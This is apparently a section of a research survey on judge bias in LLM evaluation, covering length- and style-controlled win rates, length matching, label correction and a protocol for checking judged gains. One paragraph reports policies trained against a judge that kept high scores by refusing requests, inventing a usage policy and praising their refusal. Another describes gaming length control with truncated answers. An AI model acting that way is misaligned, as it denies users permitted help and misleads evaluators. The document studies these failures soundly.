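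Adjusting win rates for answer length changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model averaged 2,616 characters per answer, against 2,049 for the baseline, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters, and its win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. The adjustment also narrowed the win-rate gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10.

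The method can be gamed with very short answers. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a weak penalty on large values of the length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced this to 12.2%.

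At the other extreme, the same penalty could leave some of a model's length advantage in its adjusted score. If the model's answers are always at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh feature stays between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can't separate its effect from that of the model's overall strength, and the penalty shifts the estimated effect toward strength.

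### Style control on Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

Chatbot Arena's operators extended the idea to formatting and applied it to human votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k c_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The features $f_k$ are the number of tokens in each answer and its counts of headings, bold passages and lists, and $c_k$ is the weight that voters give to each feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in an answer of 40 tokens than in one of 520. All models share the same weights. This avoids the problem of a single model whose answers are always long, but it assumes that voters reward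 length equally whichever model wrote the answer.

In LMSYS's analysis, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, an answer whose relative length is one standard deviation greater would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was due to the length of the answers that contain them.

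| Model | Rank, all prompts | Rank, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that they had been winning votes through presentation.

Li and colleagues added nearly the same features to Arena-Hard's scoring. Style control raised the correlation between its ranking of models and the style-controlled human ranking from 94.9% to 98.6%. They also tested five versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with different style instructions, whose scores ranged from 37.5 to 53.5 before the adjustment and from 34.9 to 41.7 after it. A perfect adjustment would have made their scores equal, unless the instructions also changed the content. The version told to use more Markdown scored seven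 points above the version told to use none before the adjustment and five points below it afterward, so the control may have overcorrected for formatting.

A regression adjusts only for the features included in it, and leaderboards keep adding more. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two more terms in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the same company's model had written the earlier turns. The weights also don't always transfer from one kind of vote to another. Arena went back to the unadjusted formula for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

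Training against a judge can teach a model to exploit features that style controls don't adjust for. The Llama policies that Liu and colleagues trained kept their high scores under style control by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy to justify the refusal, and then praising the refusal as appropriate.

### When longer answers are better

The main objection to these adjustments is that length and structure can be part of an answer's quality. LMSYS acknowledges this with the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A regression on existing votes would treat some of that improvement as an effect of length and remove it.

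In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges mostly reward the extra information in long answers. A GPT-4 answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. They then prompted GPT-4 in three ways and had both people and a GPT-4 judge compare the results with its ordinary answers. One prompt, called "quality", asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

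| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People preferred the quality prompt's answers in 66.7% of comparisons, yet the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, which would mean no improvement. Part of the gap arises because people compared the answers as written, while the regression estimates the result for answers of equal length. But in the last two columns, which compare answers of similar length, people still preferred the quality prompt's answers 58.9% of the time.

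For those columns, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sets of baseline answers, ranging from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and matched each tested answer with a baseline in the same length range. This avoids the need for a regression, but two matched answers can still differ by almost 200 words. GPT-4 may also write worse answers when it has to meet a word count, which would inflate the tested answers' scores.

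Length matching suggests that most of one set of DPO gains did not come from longer answers. Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters wrote answers about 40% longer after DPO. Their win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against length-matched baselines, so between two-thirds and five-sixths of each gain remained.

A simpler way to match lengths is to discard pairs whose lengths differ. *reWordBench* (2025) compared two reward models this way, keeping only pairs of chosen answers within three tokens of each other in length. The new reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of these pairs in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs left, so the standard error is three to five points and the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie.

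Experts' preferences can be just as hard to interpret as those of AI judges. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards of quality. The better work was usually longer. For 300 comparisons, they regenerated the weaker answer to be the longer one, and they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the better work. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Under that assumption, a share above half means the weaker answer tended to win once it was longer.

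Yang and colleagues caution that this may not be a bias, because good legal work often has to cover unusual cases. Regenerating the weaker answer to make it longer could also have improved it. The experiment shows that length matters to lawyers but cannot establish how much weight they should give it.

A more modest goal is to remove only the reward for length that goes beyond what people give. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with a regression on the gap between the two scores:

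$$J_i - H_i = a + b\,L_i + e_i$$

where $J_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, $H_i$ is the average human score, $L_i$ is the standardized length and $e_i$ is what the line leaves unexplained. If $b$ is positive, the judge rewards length more than people do. The demonstration used simulated ratings with a length bias built in. The regression found a slope of 0.23 points per standard deviation, while none of the five earlier checks, which covered matters such as consistency and agreement with people, had revealed the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a similar regression on human and AI scores to measure how much judges favour their own answers, with a separate length term for each judge.

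Human scores are unnecessary when the right preference is known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. It also describes how the mix of pairs can hide a related bias toward informative answers. On one test of judges that read images and text, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were over 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance.

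### Changing the answers or the judge

Style-matched rewriting tests for the effect of style more directly than any regression. A separate model rewrites both answers in the same tone, format and length, and the judge compares the rewritten versions. Any advantage that remains should come from content rather than from headings or friendliness. In the closest precedent, Feuer and colleagues made one model's answers sarcastic, repetitive or shorter but left the baseline's answers unchanged.

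This method is weak because the rewriting model may drop useful content, as it did when Feuer and colleagues had a model compress answers, or may correct a mistake. A researcher can check for this by rewriting a few hundred answers to questions with known solutions and scoring them before and after. If the number of correct answers changes, the rewriting is altering more than style.

Using a judge from another model family addresses a different problem, the tendency of judges to favour models from their own family. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's lower, than people did. Its ranking had a correlation of 93.2% with Chatbot Arena, against 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 96.5% for the two combined. But the correlation was only 77.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% for Llama-3-70B, so an unrelated judge can easily be worse.

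In a small comparison by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, acting as judges, ranked five models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. Such agreement makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for a gain, but the judges could still all share a bias.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) gives a good example of changing one factor at a time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with several methods for limiting length. They first recalculated the Arena-Hard scores with length control, using the same answers and verdicts. Separately, they had a second judge score the same answers in place of GPT-4.1. Their method kept its lead over the other two length-limiting methods in both checks. If the lead had disappeared in one check, they would have known which factor was responsible.

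Evaluators can also give the judge a reference answer, which made GPT-4 much better at catching wrong mathematics answers in Zheng and colleagues' trial. Having the judge write its own solution first, as Arena-Hard does, takes less effort but helps only if that solution is right. If a model's judged gain shrinks when the judge has references, the judge had probably been missing errors. References work for mathematics and factual questions, but a request for a poem or personal advice has no single right answer, so a reference might lead the judge to penalize good answers that differ from it.

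People can catch factual errors that a judge would miss if they check the facts separately from rating the answer overall. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking people which answer they prefer may therefore reproduce the judge's bias. A correctness check should ask them only to find errors, and should hide the judge's verdict and the model's name, since either could influence how hard they look.

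### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Xia and colleagues correct the training labels instead of the test scores. They use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. The AI judge first labels the human-labelled pairs as well. The corrected DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{AI}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{human}} w_i\left[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\right]$$

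where $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of AI-labelled and human-labelled pairs, $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, $\hat z_i$ is the AI label, $z_i$ is the human label and $w_i$ is a weight.

When the two labels agree, the bracket is zero and the pair doesn't affect the correction. When they disagree, the logarithms cancel and the bracket reduces to $-u_i$, where $u_i$ is $\beta$ times the lead that training has given the AI's choice over the human's. The correction then adds $w_i u_i/n$ to the loss, and training reduces that lead. The lead can fall without limit, so a model that memorized the few disputed pairs could keep lowering its loss without learning anything general. This would be more likely with a small human sample.

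The weights are needed when the human-labelled answers come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Each weight is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in the comparison. Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. These ratios can be very large for long answers. If each answer's log-probability is 5 higher under the first model than under the second, the weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a single comparison can outweigh the rest. Collecting human labels on answers from the first model makes every weight equal to one.

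Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, applies the same subtraction to an estimated win rate, so it is also useful for evaluation. Suppose an AI judge prefers the trained model in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On 400 comparisons that people have also labelled, the judge prefers it in 61% and people in 54%. Subtracting that 7-point gap from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

The correction removes the bias but adds little precision in this example. If the judge and the human labelers disagree on 20% of pairs, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human labels alone. The 10,000 AI labels add much more precision when the judge agrees with people more often.

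Xia and colleagues tested their methods on sentiment generation, summarization and dialogue, and report results close to those of models trained entirely on clean labels. In some of these tests, another model provided the labels instead of humans. They did not test mathematics or programming, so we don't know whether better labels would prevent losses there. Better labels would not help if the loss comes from how preference training changes the model, as in Yuan's experiment, where the labels were correct by construction. Human labels also reflect people's preference for longer answers, so the correction moves training toward what people prefer, which may differ from what is accurate.

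### Comparing models at equal training strength

Many papers compare each method's best chat model, which is often the one trained hardest. A matched comparison instead scores every saved checkpoint at every learning rate on both kinds of test, then plots judged score against answer-key accuracy, with one curve per method. The SimPO learning-rate sweep is a small version of this comparison.

A method that gains more chat quality than another but loses more arithmetic accuracy may only have been trained further. Suppose method A ends with a win rate of 50% and a GSM8K accuracy of 55%, while method B ends at 45% and 67%. If an earlier checkpoint of A also scored 45% and 67%, the two methods may have the same tradeoff. If A's win rate was only 40% when its accuracy was 67%, B is the better method at that accuracy.

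Researchers can also match models by how far they have moved from the starting point. They sample answers $y_i$ from the trained model and estimate the KL divergence as

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $N$ is now the number of sampled answers. This is a better measure of training strength than the number of steps, because one step at a high learning rate can change a model more than several at a low one. But the total grows with the length of the answers, so a wordier model can seem to have moved further even if it changed no more per token. The choice of prompts matters too. A model may have barely moved on chat prompts and a long way on mathematics problems, so it is sensible to measure both.

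Comparing models at equal divergence can also help test whether an AI judge's errors caused a loss. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same answers, one with AI labels and one with human labels, and compare their GSM8K scores at the same divergence. If both copies lose the same amount, the judge's errors are probably not the cause.

As a precaution in any of these comparisons, researchers can choose checkpoints with one set of questions and report scores on another, because the best of 20 checkpoints' noisy scores will usually be higher than that checkpoint's true performance.

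### A protocol for one new model

A researcher with one starting model and one preference dataset could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, choose the tests and scoring rules and decide how large a loss would matter, such as five points. Score the starting model on everything.
2. Train at three learning rates with at least three random seeds each, and save five checkpoints per run. Measure the KL divergence of each checkpoint on chat and mathematics prompts.
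3. Score every checkpoint on one judge-scored test and on answer-key tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. Rescore the saved outputs with a second parser, and rerun any truncated answers with a higher limit.
4. For the judged test, report the raw score, the length- and style-controlled scores and the score from a judge in another model family.
5. Choose one trained model and have people compare its answers with the starting model's on 400 prompts, without knowing which is which. This gives a 95% margin of about five points. At the median pace of Yang and colleagues' lawyers, just under two minutes per comparison, it would take about 13 hours.
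6. Have other people look only for errors in a sample of the same answers, without seeing any verdicts.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The judge strongly prefers the trained model, but people don't, or the error check finds more mistakes in its answers | Judge exploitation |
| The answer-key loss survives rescoring, recurs across seeds and grows with KL divergence | Real tradeoff |
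| A second parser or a higher output limit removes the loss, and an equivalence test excludes a loss of five points | Measurement artifact |
| People prefer the trained model about as often as the judge does, the error check finds no more mistakes, and answer-key scores are equivalent or better | Real improvement without a tradeoff |

A single run can match more than one row, because the first row concerns the judged gain and the next two concern the answer-key loss. If the gain disappears only under style control, the adjustment may have removed something that made the answers better, so the choice between the first row and the last should be based on the votes and the error check.
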